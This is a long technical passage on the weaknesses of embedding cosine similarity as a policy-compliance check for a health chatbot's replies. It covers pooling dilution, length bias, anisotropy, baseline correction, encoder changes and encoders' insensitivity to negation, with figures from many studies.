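The forbidden sentence would score 0 alone, but it lowers the reply's score by about 0.001. If further violations also pointed along $v$, 12 of the 20 sentences would have to break the rule before the score fell below 0.60. A forbidden sentence pointing in exactly the opposite direction to the policy would not change the score, because the sum would be $18u$, which points in the same direction as $20u$.

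Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, prove a general version of this dilution. For $k$ unit-length sentence vectors, let $C_{\text{pair}}$ be the average cosine distance between two of them. The average distance between a sentence and the pooled vector is then

$$C_{\text{mean}} = 1 - \sqrt{1 - \frac{k-1}{k}\,C_{\text{pair}}}.$$

The more the sentences differ, the worse the pooled vector represents them on average. In the example, $C_{\text{pair}}$ is 0.1 and $C_{\text{mean}}$ is about 0.049, so the sentences' average cosine with the pooled vector is about 0.951. The average is high because the compliant sentences have a cosine of 0.999, so it doesn't show that the forbidden one has a cosine of only 0.053.

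Averaging a text's sentence vectors approximates its embedding reasonably well, although real encoders read the text as a whole. Lee and colleagues found that a weighted sum of a document's sentence embeddings accounted for about 88% of the variation in the document's embedding. Gao and colleagues joined groups of ten sentences from scientific abstracts and embedded each group as one text with the encoder BGE-large. The more the sentences in a group differed from one another, the further the group's embedding lay from theirs (rank correlation 0.88).

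They also tested the effects of length and variety separately. Some of their texts repeated one sentence up to ten times, while others combined it with random sentences from the same collection. Both kinds of text drew the embeddings closer together, but on the scientific abstracts the random mixtures had about three times the effect. A search for the original sentence still found the repeated version almost every time, but it found the mixed versions much less reliably. A long reply that stays on one subject therefore causes less trouble than one that covers side effects and opening hours and briefly mentions a dose.

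### Why longer texts can score higher

Length can also raise a cosine when the content has nothing to do with the policy. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, explain this by treating each token's vector as the sum of a component $\mu$, which all tokens share, and random variation. Averaging more tokens leaves $\mu$ intact while the variation cancels out, so the vectors of longer texts point closer to $\mu$ and to one another. For texts of $m$ and $n$ tokens, the expected cosine is approximately

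$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho/m}\,\sqrt{1+\rho/n}},$$

where $\rho$ is the average squared length of the random part of a token's vector, divided by the squared length of $\mu$.

For example, suppose $\rho$ is 10 and the policy is 10 tokens long. A 10-token reply has an expected cosine of 0.50 with the policy, and a 100-token reply has 0.67. With a threshold of 0.60, the short reply fails and the long one passes, although both consist of random tokens. As replies get longer, the expected cosine approaches 0.71, and this limit is below 1 because the policy is short.

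Mitra and Kumar say that the effect grows with the strength of the shared component $\mu$, but their formula implies that it is largest at an intermediate strength. All cosines are already close to 1 when $\mu$ is very strong, and they stay close to 0 when it is very weak. Their model also leaves out meaning, although the tokens of a real reply share a subject and averaging does not cancel that similarity.

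Their tests used vectors from inside language models. In four models that write code, the relative length of equivalent programs explained 52% to 75% of the variation in a measure of how close Python was to other programming languages. In Mistral-7B, length explained 23% of the variation in cosine similarity between English sentences and their French translations, and 33% for German translations.

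Text encoders differ in how much their cosine scores rise with text length. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* reports a test on 20,000 Reddit comments, each cut to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. From the shortest to the longest versions, the average cosine between comments rose from 0.904 to 0.968 with DeBERTa, a language model not trained to compare sentences, and from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE, which was trained to do so. With mpnet, another trained encoder, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with no steady trend. Longer excerpts also have more varied content, so the test does not separate the effect of length from that of variety, though either is a problem for a developer who uses a fixed threshold.

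The same work offers a way to detect the problem. An earlier analysis had found that conservative Reddit users' comments became more alike after late 2022, compared with liberal users' comments. When the researchers replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, 81% of that difference remained, so most of it reflected how much people wrote. If the health service's scores drifted during conversations, it could run the same test by swapping each reply for a random one of similar length from elsewhere. If the drift remained, length would be the likely cause, and the service could then compare only replies of similar length or set a separate threshold for each range of lengths.

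### Scoring each sentence

A developer can avoid dilution by splitting the reply into sentences, scoring each one and keeping the worst score. In the 20-sentence example, the worst score is 0 and the check flags the reply. Splitting also removes most of the bias towards the start or end of a reply, because the encoder processes each sentence separately.

Checking each sentence separately produces more false alarms. If the check wrongly flags 1% of acceptable sentences and these errors are independent, it flags an acceptable reply of $n$ sentences with probability $1 - 0.99^n$.

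| Sentences in the reply | Acceptable replies flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 4.9% |
| 20 | 18.2% |
| 40 | 33.1% |

Errors within a reply probably tend to occur together, which would lower these figures. Longer replies would still trigger more false alarms, whereas before, their length helped to hide violations. To bring the false-alarm rate for a 20-sentence reply back to 1%, the developer would need a threshold that wrongly flags only about one acceptable sentence in 2,000. A threshold that lenient would also miss more violations.

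The rate for single sentences may already be well above 1%. "I hope you feel better soon" is harmless but has little to do with dosing, so it could easily have a lower cosine with the policy than a sentence that states a dose. Scoring a response by its worst sentence makes more sense when the reference is an example of forbidden advice and the worst sentence is the one closest to it.

Splitting also removes each sentence from its context. In "Some people take four tablets at once. Never do that", the first sentence looks like a violation on its own. Overlapping groups of two or three sentences keep more of the context but bring back some dilution. In the idealized case, one forbidden sentence beside one compliant sentence scores 1/√2, or 0.71, and beside two it scores 2/√5, or 0.89. Both would pass a threshold of 0.60, so the developer has to choose a new threshold for each group size. Late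 chunking can preserve context without larger groups, but the vector for a forbidden sentence then also reflects the acceptable sentences around it.

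## How the shape of the embedding space sets the scores

A threshold of 0.60 can be strict with one encoder and useless with another, because encoders differ in how they spread texts across directions. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) used six common encoders to score the same 1,379 sentence pairs and compared the cosines with human similarity ratings, rescaled to 0–1. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average rating of 0.763 with one encoder, meaning the sentences said much the same thing, and 0.189 with another, meaning they were barely related.

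At a threshold of 0.8, the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 accepted 17.5% of the pairs and gte-base accepted 84.5%, while people rated 24.5% of them at 0.8 or higher. But all six encoders ranked the pairs about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.813 to 0.864 against the human ratings, so they differed mainly in the scale of their scores.

### Random directions and a shared direction

If an encoder spread its embeddings evenly over all directions, two unrelated texts would have a cosine close to 0. If we rotate the axes so that one of two unit vectors in $d$ dimensions lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of the other vector. That vector's squared coordinates add up to 1, and because its direction is random, each has the same average, $1/d$. The cosine has a mean of 0 by symmetry, so its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.03 when $d$ is 1,024. A score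 of 0.60 would then be 19 standard deviations above the mean.

Most encoders are far from this ideal because their embeddings have a component in common. Suppose that each embedding is the sum of a vector $m$, which every text shares, and a remainder that varies from text to text. Let the remainders of unrelated texts be independent, with an average of zero and a mean square length of $s^2$. The dot product of two embeddings then averages $\|m\|^2$, and the squared length of each averages $\|m\|^2 + s^2$, so

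$$\cos \approx \frac{\|m\|^2}{\|m\|^2 + s^2}.$$

If $m$ is three times as long as $s$, the cosine similarity is about 0.9, even between the dosing rule and an unrelated text such as a soup recipe.

When all embeddings have length 1, the denominator is 1 and the baseline, the expected cosine of two unrelated texts, is $\|m\|^2$. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, estimated $m$ for 38 encoders from 100,000 English Wikipedia sentences. The length of $m$ ranged from 0.19 to 0.86, which implies baselines from about 0.04 to 0.74. More than half of the encoders had a baseline above 0.56, but Ren and colleagues deliberately added models with a long shared vector, so that proportion is weak evidence about encoders in general.

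The shared vector affects the score because cosine measures the angle between two vectors at the origin. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a dot product of 99 and a squared length of 101 each, so their cosine is 99/101, or 0.98. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1, though the distance between the two points is unchanged. The example is extreme because subtracting the mean of any two different vectors leaves them pointing in opposite directions. A developer would instead estimate the mean from thousands of texts.

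### Crowding in language models

Researchers had already found an uneven spread in older word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) found that the word vectors inside three language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, also occupied a narrow cone instead of pointing in all directions, a property called anisotropy. In GPT-2, two random words had an average cosine of roughly 0.6 in the middle layers and almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh pointed out that a cosine of 0.95 between two uses of a word would mean they were nearly identical if random words averaged 0, but less alike than random words if random words averaged 0.99.

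Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced much of the average cosine between random words to a handful of dimensions. A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so they could calculate how much each dimension contributed. In one layer of the model XLNet, a single dimension out of 768 accounted for 99.6% of the average.

A dominant dimension whose value is large but nearly constant raises every score by a similar amount, so the other dimensions still determine which pairs score higher. If its value varies a lot, it determines the order as well. Timkey and van Schijndel tested for the second case by deleting the top dimension and recomputing the cosines. In BERT's eleventh layer, the new cosines accounted for only 4.6% of the variation in the old ones, compared with 99.8% for Word2Vec, an older set of word vectors.

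Setting the dominant dimensions to zero also hardly changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet. The values in these dimensions depended strongly on whether a token was a full stop or came first in the text, so a cosine computed from vectors containing them partly reflects punctuation and position.

### What training on text pairs changes

Embeddings from models not yet trained on text pairs are still crowded together. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) reports average cosines between random sentences of 0.78 to 0.98 for four Turkish language models. Training on pairs usually lowers this average by moving unrelated texts apart, but the size of the drop varies widely. The averages below come from *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026). The last column gives the share of total variance in the dimension that varies most.

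| Encoder | Trained on text pairs | Cosine of random pairs | Variance in top dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | 0.996 | 41.1% |
| BERT-base | No | 0.549 | 1.5% |
| Multilingual BERT | No | 0.445 | 0.5% |
| E5-Mistral-7B | Yes | 0.406 | 2.6% |
| E5-large | Yes | 0.696 | 0.2% |
| BGE-large | Yes | 0.308 | 0.2% |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | Yes | 0.018 | 0.4% |

With all-MiniLM-L6, a threshold of 0.60 demands real similarity. With E5-large, the average pair of random sentences passes it.

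In *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user karmiq reported that "cat" and "clock" had a cosine of 0.87 with a multilingual E5 encoder and 0.04 with a multilingual MiniLM. A developer of E5 attributed the difference to the temperature, the constant $\tau$ in the InfoNCE formula. E5 uses 0.01, whereas the usual setting for MiniLM's family is 0.05.

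A lower temperature makes a small gap count for more. In the earlier worked example, with a temperature of 0.05, the partner needed a lead of 0.2 over the unrelated text to get 98% of the total. At 0.01, a lead of 0.04 is enough. Widening the gap further barely lowers the penalty, so the scores can stay within a narrow band. The band probably lies near 1 because the encoder started as a language model whose embeddings were already crowded together. The temperature doesn't explain this position, because adding the same amount to every cosine leaves the penalty unchanged.

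Hugging Face's *E5-large* page gives the expected range of cosine scores as about 0.7 to 1.0 and states that "what matters is the relative order of the scores". Relative order is enough for a search engine, which only has to put the best document first, but a policy check with a fixed threshold depends on the absolute score, so the narrow range matters.

### When other measures beat cosine

A high baseline does not by itself make cosine a poor measure. Parupudi separates the effect of a high baseline from that of the other problem, variance concentrated in a few dimensions, by comparing 19 similarity measures on 19 encoders. Ten of the encoders were trained on text pairs and nine were plain language models, and they ranged from 22 million to 7 billion parameters. None of the measures had parameters to fit. They included cosine, the dot product, several distances and a rank correlation.

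Parupudi used each measure to score the sentence pairs in seven datasets, then computed the rank correlation between the scores and the correct labels. Three of the datasets contain graded ratings of similarity, two have labels for whether one sentence paraphrases the other, and two have labels for whether one follows from the other.

An encoder counted as concentrated if its top dimension held more than 1% of the variance. The best alternative measure beat cosine by an average of 0.055 for the nine concentrated encoders and 0.001 for the other ten. The table shows the average gain over cosine for some of the measures.

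| Measure | Concentrated encoders | Well-spread encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | +0.053 | 0.000 |
| Canberra distance (relative differences) | +0.051 | −0.004 |
| Manhattan distance (absolute differences) | +0.028 | −0.001 |
| Euclidean distance | −0.006 | 0.000 |
| Dot product | −0.152 | −0.019 |

The measures that perform best limit the influence of any single very large coordinate. Cosine similarity multiplies matching coordinates, so one that is ten times as large as another in both vectors contributes a hundred times as much to the dot product.

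Encoders trained on text pairs usually have a well-spread embedding space, but there are two exceptions. E5-Mistral was trained on text pairs, yet its space is concentrated, and alternatives to cosine rank pairs better. Multilingual BERT's space is well spread even though it wasn't trained on text pairs, and the alternatives don't improve its rankings. E5-large has a baseline cosine of 0.70, but its space has little concentration, so cosine still ranks pairs as well as any alternative. A developer using E5-large has to move the threshold but can keep using cosine.

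Parupudi also ruled out model size and vector length as explanations. Two models with 7 billion parameters had very different gains, 0.067 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.004 for SFR-Embedding-Mistral, and rescaling every vector to length 1 changed the average gain by less than 0.001. Across the 19 encoders, the share of variance in the top dimension had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the gain.

The best evidence that concentration causes the problem is an experiment that removed it. Parupudi subtracted from each vector its components along the ten directions with the most variance. On the concentrated encoders, cosine's correlation with the labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the alternatives' advantage over cosine shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10%. On the well-spread encoders, removing the top ten lowered cosine's correlation by 0.014, because those directions carried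 useful information.

For a developer, choosing a better encoder helps more than choosing a cleverer formula. Even after the repair, the study's concentrated encoders reached only 0.417, while the well-spread ones averaged 0.602 with plain cosine. However, the datasets consist of short, mostly English texts, and none tests compliance with a rule.

### Measuring the baseline on comparable texts

The baseline also depends on the texts. In *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether a drug had caused a reported side effect, using a standard list of questions. They measured agreement partly by the cosine between the model's written reasons and an expert's. Reasons that answered unrelated questions had a cosine of about 0.30 to 0.40. Heckmann and colleagues took this to mean that the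 embeddings were spread evenly enough not to need whitening, a correction described below.

Their choice was reasonable for an encoder trained on text pairs, but 0.30 to 0.40 is a high range for unrelated answers. If the encoder's 768-number embeddings were spread evenly in all directions, nearly all random pairs would score within 0.11 of zero. Part of the excess probably comes from the texts, which all discuss drug reports in stock phrases. For most questions the experts wrote almost the same explanation in every case, and a single direction held 91.8% of the variance in the embeddings. The model's reasons had an average cosine of 0.563 with the experts'. That is only about 0.2 above the score for unrelated answers, although it would suggest moderate agreement on a scale that starts at 0.

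Nearly all of the health service chatbot's replies concern health, so a baseline from random Wikipedia sentences would be too low. The service should instead score its policy vector against a few hundred of the chatbot's replies on matters such as appointments and opening hours, and compare every later score with the average of these scores.

### Correcting the score

The simplest correction is to subtract the baseline, as Ethayarajh did. If $b$ is the baseline and $c$ the cosine, a developer can also stretch the result so that 1 still means the same direction:

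$$c' = \frac{c-b}{1-b}.$$

Correcting for the baseline changes a cosine of 0.80 to 0.33 with E5-large, whose baseline is about 0.70, but leaves it at 0.80 with all-MiniLM-L6. The corrected score is easier to interpret, but it keeps replies in the same order, so the same replies pass once the threshold is corrected too.

Tacheny fits a more flexible curve for each encoder, which converts its cosines to the scale of human ratings without reversing the order of any two pairs. Before this calibration, between 29.0% and 73.4% of the pairs that scored at least 0.8 were truly similar, depending on the encoder. Afterwards the range was 78.9% to 85.9%. Some disagreement remained because two encoders put pairs in opposite orders in 8.0% to 14.8% of the possible comparisons, and a curve that never reverses the order of pairs can't correct that.

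The calibrated scale depends on the ratings used to fit it. When Tacheny applied the same curves to two datasets whose annotators had followed different instructions, the calibrated scores were too low. For all-mpnet-base-v2, calibration raised the average error on one of these datasets from 0.041 to about 0.11. A curve fitted to similarity ratings may not reliably measure compliance with a dosing rule.

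### Correcting the vectors

Centering subtracts the average embedding $\mu$ from both vectors before taking the cosine:

$$\cos(a-\mu,\; b-\mu).$$

Centering removes the component that the embeddings share, so unrelated texts score near 0 on average. Unlike subtracting a baseline from the score, it can change which of two replies scores higher. Ren and colleagues tested centering and a similar method that projects out the direction of the mean embedding $\mu$. Projection clearly improved classification for 29 of 38 encoders and clearly worsened it for none. The gains were small, at most 0.7 percentage points for the five encoders they examined in detail, and all-MiniLM-L6, which has almost no shared component, gained nothing. Search performance got worse for four of the 38 encoders.

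The average has to come from texts encoded in the same way as those to be scored. For one E5 model that accepts instructions, Ren and colleagues found that the average vector pointed in nearly the same direction whether they used sentences in English or in ten languages, but adding an instruction to classify the text turned the vector by about 30 degrees. If the health service subtracts the average of its own replies, it removes what they have in common, including the general subject of medicine, and leaves their differences. That is probably what it wants, though centring might not separate a rule from its reversal.

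Centering cannot help when a dimension varies too much, because subtracting the average does not change the variation. Timkey and van Schijndel saw this in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where centering brought no improvement. Standardizing also divides each dimension by its standard deviation. Suppose that across a large collection of vectors both coordinates average 0, but the standard deviation is 10 for the first and 1 for the second. Centering leaves (10, 1) and (10, −1) unchanged, with a cosine of 0.98, while standardizing turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0.

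In Timkey and van Schijndel's comparison with human ratings of word similarity, standardizing was the most successful of four corrections and improved agreement with the ratings in every layer except the early ones of BERT. The comparison used plain language models, which need such correction most. However, standardizing rescales every axis, so a dimension that barely varies, and may contain only noise, gets as much weight as an informative one.

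Whitening centres the embeddings, finds the directions of greatest variance and divides the component along each by its standard deviation. The corrected embeddings have the same variance in every direction, not just along the axes, and no correlation between dimensions.

The evidence is mostly against whitening as a complete cure for anisotropy. Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024), in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, applied five versions of whitening to the embeddings of eight models. Average accuracy on seven classification tasks fell for every model, for example from 84.5% to 77.3% for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and from 81.5% to 66.2% for LLaMA. Whitening improved sentence similarity ratings for plain BERT and LLaMA but worsened them for the OpenAI encoder.

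Some of LLaMA's loss may be an artefact, because its embeddings have 4,096 dimensions and one of the datasets had only 3,777 texts, too few to estimate the variance in every direction. But Ren and colleagues used 100,000 sentences to estimate the variances, and whitening still lowered the scores of all five encoders they tried, by 0.6 to 5.2 percentage points. An E5 model with a baseline of about 0.72 lost the most, although it had seemed to need correction most.

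A likely reason is that whitening magnifies the directions in which texts hardly differ. If one direction has a ten-thousandth of the variance of another, whitening scales it by a factor 100 times larger. Forooghi and colleagues found an almost perfectly even spread for LLaMA 2 after whitening but much lower accuracy, so an even spread is not a goal in itself.

### Comparing ranks instead of values

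A rank measure replaces cosine and leaves the vectors unchanged. It ranks the coordinates within each vector by value, then correlates the two sets of ranks. For example, (50, 1, 2, 3) and (60, 3, 2, 1) have a cosine of 0.999 because the first coordinate is much larger than the others. Their ranks, (4, 1, 2, 3) and (4, 3, 2, 1), have a correlation of only 0.2.

Ranks require no collection of reference texts, so they are convenient when a developer has only a few examples. But they discard the size of each difference, and Timkey and van Schijndel found that ranks often helped less than standardizing or removing the top directions. Ranks made no difference on Parupudi's well-spread encoders. None of Parupudi's alternatives helped those encoders on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs with nearly the same words in a different order. The correlation with the correct labels stayed at 0.236.

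The health service should start with an encoder trained on text pairs, check that no dimension dominates, and measure the baseline on its own replies. If it corrects the vectors, centering is the mildest option. It has to apply any correction to the policy vector and every reply, then set a new threshold.

### Changing the encoder

The average vector, the variances and the baseline are all specific to one version of one encoder, and an update changes them, sometimes by a lot. Ren and colleagues measured the length of the average vector as 0.82 for bge-base-en and 0.59 for its successor, version 1.5, which lowers the implied baseline from 0.67 to 0.35. A team that updated the encoder but kept its threshold of 0.60 would have gone from passing most unrelated replies to failing most of them.

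Changing the encoder also makes the stored policy vector useless, even if the new encoder is just as good and has the same baseline. Rotating all the vectors together does not change their cosines, so training does not determine how the space is oriented. Suppose the old encoder puts the policy at (3, 4) and a reply at (4, 3), with a cosine of 0.96. The new encoder rotates everything by 90 degrees, which puts the policy at (−4, 3) and the reply at (−3, 4), and their cosine is still 0.96. But if the developer keeps the old policy vector, (3, 4), its cosine with the reply's new vector is 7/25, or 0.28.

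Search engines have the same problem on a larger scale, because they may store vectors for millions of documents. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) proposed using a sample of texts embedded by both models to learn a map that converts new vectors to the old space. On text collections, the maps recovered 95% to 99% of the search results that re-encoding every document would have given.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) obtained much poorer results in *When the Bill Falls*. For an upgrade from MiniLM to bge-base, a learned rotation achieved only 46.8% of the new model's recall (the share of relevant documents that appear in the top ten results). The best of five kinds of map reached 64%, while keeping the old model would have given 94.7%. Vejendla counted a result as correct if the new model would have returned it, whereas Zhao and colleagues used relevance judgements, which are closer to what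 users need. In their tests, a map beat the old model only for an upgrade within one family of encoders, and by a negligible margin.

A policy check doesn't need a map between the old and new embedding spaces, because re-embedding the policy takes one pass through the new encoder. Past scores are harder to replace. If a service's average score drops from 0.72 to 0.55 on the day it updates its encoder, the update may account for the entire drop. To compare scores from before and after the update, the service has to re-embed the old replies, which it can do only if it stored their text. It can also run both encoder versions side by side for a few weeks.

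The record should also include the exact input format. Texts given to E5 need the word "query" or "passage" in front, and Hugging Face warns that performance suffers without it. A provider might update a hosted encoder without notice. The service can detect this by embedding the same twenty sentences every day and comparing each vector with its stored original. The cosine between the two should stay at 1, apart from rounding.

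## Why opposite statements can score almost the same

A reply can score almost the same against a rule and its opposite, even with a good encoder, a measured baseline and a suitable threshold. For example, "Do not give individual dosing advice" and "Give individual dosing advice" require opposite behaviour from the chatbot, but they share a subject and most of their words. Their embeddings therefore tend to be close together, and a reply that is near one is usually near the other.

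### What opposites have in common

Language models learn a word's meaning largely from the words around it. This works because words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts, which linguists call the distributional hypothesis. But opposites appear in similar contexts too. "This dose is safe" and "This dose is dangerous" are both ordinary sentences, and "should" can replace "must" almost anywhere, as "four" can replace "two". *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason embeddings respond so weakly to negation and antonyms.

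Training on text pairs does little to correct the problem. The unrelated texts in a training batch are mostly about other topics, so the encoder can achieve a low penalty just by matching topics. It has to separate a statement from its opposite only when both appear in the same batch, which rarely happens unless the developer puts them there.

The human ratings that researchers use to test encoders have a similar gap, because the usual scale has no level for contradiction. Cao (2025) points out in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* that the scale depends mainly on topic. Two texts get 0 if they are on different topics, 0.2 if they share only a topic, and 0.6 if they are roughly equivalent but differ in some important information.

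Reversing a sentence also changes fewer words than rephrasing it. The Jaccard index measures lexical overlap by dividing the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number that appear in either. The dosing rule and its reversal share four of six words, an overlap of 0.67. "Never tell a patient how much medicine to take" means much the same as the rule but shares none of its words, so the overlap is 0. If a score depends even partly on wording, this difference raises the reversal's score relative to the paraphrase's.

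In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) compared sentences with versions that contained an antonym or an added negation. They found that the embeddings changed less than expected in every model, and suggest that this is because the two versions share most of their words.

### How far apart the two scores can be

Let $p$ be the embedding of a rule, $q$ the embedding of its reversal and $x$ the embedding of any output. Cosine ignores length, so we can give all three a length of 1. The difference between the output's two scores is then

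$$\cos(x,p) - \cos(x,q) = x\cdot p - x\cdot q = x\cdot(p-q).$$

A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), and $x$ has length 1. Using the earlier formula for the distance between unit vectors, we get

$$|\cos(x,p) - \cos(x,q)| \le \|p-q\| = \sqrt{2\,(1-\cos(p,q))}.$$

| Cosine between rule and reversal | Largest possible gap between an output's scores |
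|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 |

Suppose the health service accidentally deletes "do not" from its stored rule, and the two versions have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Then no reply's score can change by more than 0.20. A reply that scored 0.71 against the correct rule would still score at least 0.56 against the opposite one.

The gap would usually be much smaller than 0.20. It reaches 0.20 only if the output points exactly along $p-q$, where its cosine is 0.1 with the rule and −0.1 with the reversed rule. For an output in a random direction in 1,024 dimensions, the typical gap is 0.20/√1024, or about 0.006.

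The limit also applies when the policy vector stays fixed and the reply changes. If "You should take two tablets" and "You should not take two tablets" have a cosine similarity of 0.98, their scores against any policy vector differ by at most 0.20.

A small gap can still be informative. Suppose that one axis of the embedding space represents the subject of dosing and another represents whether the text forbids or permits it. The rule is at (0.995, 0.1) and its reversal is at (0.995, −0.1), so their cosine is 0.98. A reply that breaks the rule has coordinates (0.7, −0.05) on these two axes. A reply that follows the rule but says less about doses has coordinates (0.5, 0.05). The rest of each reply's vector lies along other axes.

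| Reply | Cosine with rule | Cosine with reversal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule | 0.69 | 0.70 | −0.01 |
| Follows the rule | 0.50 | 0.49 | +0.01 |

With a threshold of 0.60, the check passes the violation and flags the compliant reply. The difference between the two cosines ranks the replies correctly, but it is only 0.01 either way. Contrast scores rely on this difference, so they work only if the encoder represents permission in a consistent direction and other variation along that direction is smaller than the difference.

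### Tests with reversed sentences

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the encoder SONAR. In the original sentence, additional funding "may be available" for a grant programme. Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original, while "may not be available" gave 0.98. The negated sentence perhaps scored higher because it had one extra word rather than two.

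The example is weaker than it looks because the second sentence does not strictly contradict the first. "May be available" and "may not be available" can both be true while the decision is still open. The sentence is also 44 words long, so a single word has little influence on the whole embedding.

Cao's tests, from April 2025, are broader. Cao took pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity, used a program to create a negated version of the first sentence in each pair, and checked whether each encoder placed the first sentence closer to its negation or to its partner. The encoders included the BGE, E5 and GTE families.

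For pairs that people rated below 0.2, the encoders placed the original sentence closer to its negation than to its partner in 99% of cases. For pairs rated 0.6 to 0.8, the negation was closer in 52%. For near-paraphrases, rated 0.8 or higher, the partner was closer in 77%. The encoders therefore scored a negated sentence about as close to the original as one that people rate "roughly equivalent". That is a serious error for a policy check, but the encoders did not ignore negation completely, because they would then hardly ever have placed the paraphrase closer.

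*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) compared different kinds of change. Its program converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, alters the graph and turns it back into a sentence. For example, "The snake bites the tiger" can become "The tiger bites the snake". The researchers kept only the altered sentences that a separate model confidently labelled as contradictions, and two human annotators agreed that the meaning had changed in at least 98% of a sample. They then tested 29 encoders. The table shows how often the altered sentence scored at least as high as a true paraphrase.

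| Change | Altered sentence scored at least as high |
|---|---|
| Antonym | 31% |
| Negation | 29% |
| Swapped roles | 21% |
| Detail removed | 10% |
| More general word ("animal" for "snake") | 9% |

The results depended heavily on how the paraphrases were worded. When the true paraphrases shared most of their words with the original, many encoders scored above 0.9 on a combined measure of accuracy and AUROC. When ChatGPT wrote more varied paraphrases, the best encoder scored 0.80 and most scored below 0.7. Encoders' rankings on this test correlated only moderately (0.54) with their rankings on MTEB, a popular general benchmark. The small encoder that led its size class on MTEB finished in the bottom half of this test.

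Changes in quantity are even harder for encoders to detect. Deng, Duan and colleagues (*Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, 2025) wrote 1,000 financial questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" Each had two answers that differed only in the number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. Across 13 encoders and 18 ways of writing the numbers, the correct answer had the higher cosine similarity to the question in 54% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

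Encoders built from large language models averaged 56% and smaller ones 51%. NV-Embed-v2 reached 74% on decimals such as 0.8 but only 49% on four-digit numbers. The task requires an encoder to represent that 20 is more than 15, which is harder than registering that a number has changed, so the result doesn't show that the two answers have the same embedding. But applying a rule such as "never recommend more than four tablets a day" requires this kind of comparison, and the order of the two scores was close to random.

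Changes in obligation or certainty have received less attention. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* found that a deployed check did worse when "must" became "should" or a quantity changed than when a sentence gained a negation. Truong and colleagues give an example about certainty in which, with the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2, "Global warming is real" had a cosine of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" and 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real".

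### A direction that the score hardly uses

Research on images gives the clearest evidence that an embedding can contain negation while the cosine fails to reflect it. Models such as CLIP embed pictures and captions in the same space, so users can search for pictures with a phrase. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) ranked pictures by their similarity to "a dog" and to "no dog", and did the same for other objects. The two rankings should be roughly the reverse of each other, but their rank correlation was 0.94. In "no X" searches, a picture without the object scored above one with it only 11% of the time.

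They then subtracted the embedding of each object's name from the embedding of the same name with "not" in front. These differences pointed in similar directions for different objects, with an average cosine of 0.62. Ranking pictures by this direction alone gave an AUROC of 0.70 for detecting the object's absence. CLIP's text embeddings therefore contain information about negation, but it adds so little to the total that the named object determines the ranking.

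Alshehri and colleagues tested this explanation by splitting the embedding of each search phrase into a part that comes from the named objects and a remainder. When they gave the remainder more weight, the AUROC for "not X" rose from 0.12 to about 0.66. The same method failed for "neither X nor Y" because the remainder had a consistent direction but the wrong one, with an AUROC of 0.17. A developer therefore can't assume that every kind of reversal has a usable direction.

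Five versions of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned to handle negation or word order better still scored between 0.09 and 0.19 on "no X" searches. A simpler method, which scores each picture for the presence of the object and then reverses the result, reached 0.89. The health service could similarly compare replies with examples of dosing advice and flag those with high scores, which would put the prohibition in the decision rule instead of the text.

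*The Sound of Absence* (Kuan and Lee, 2026) found the same weakness in models that match sound recordings with text. Captions such as "a sound of cat meowing" and "no cat meowing sound" had similar embeddings. When the name of an absent sound was added to a search phrase ("with no human speech"), the share of searches that ranked the right recording first fell from 34.1% to 26.1%, averaged over eight models. On a second collection, it fell from 16.1% to 14.4%.

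Kuan and Lee tried subtracting a fifth of the absent sound's embedding from the embedding of the whole phrase. This improved multiple-choice answers but barely helped searches, and they conclude that the representation is at fault. Alshehri and colleagues mainly blame how the score combines the evidence. The audio result doesn't show which explanation is right, because subtracting the sound's embedding is different from amplifying a negation direction. Both studies also compare text with pictures or recordings, so they don't show how strong such a direction is when text is compared with text.

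### Stance and topic

Two people can also disagree without either using a negation. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, study this problem on deliberation platforms, where people write opinions on a public issue and vote on each other's. An organiser might want to predict whether one person would endorse another's statement from the distance between two embeddings. For this to work, the distance should depend on stance, not on wording or style. Blair and colleagues call this an invariance problem.

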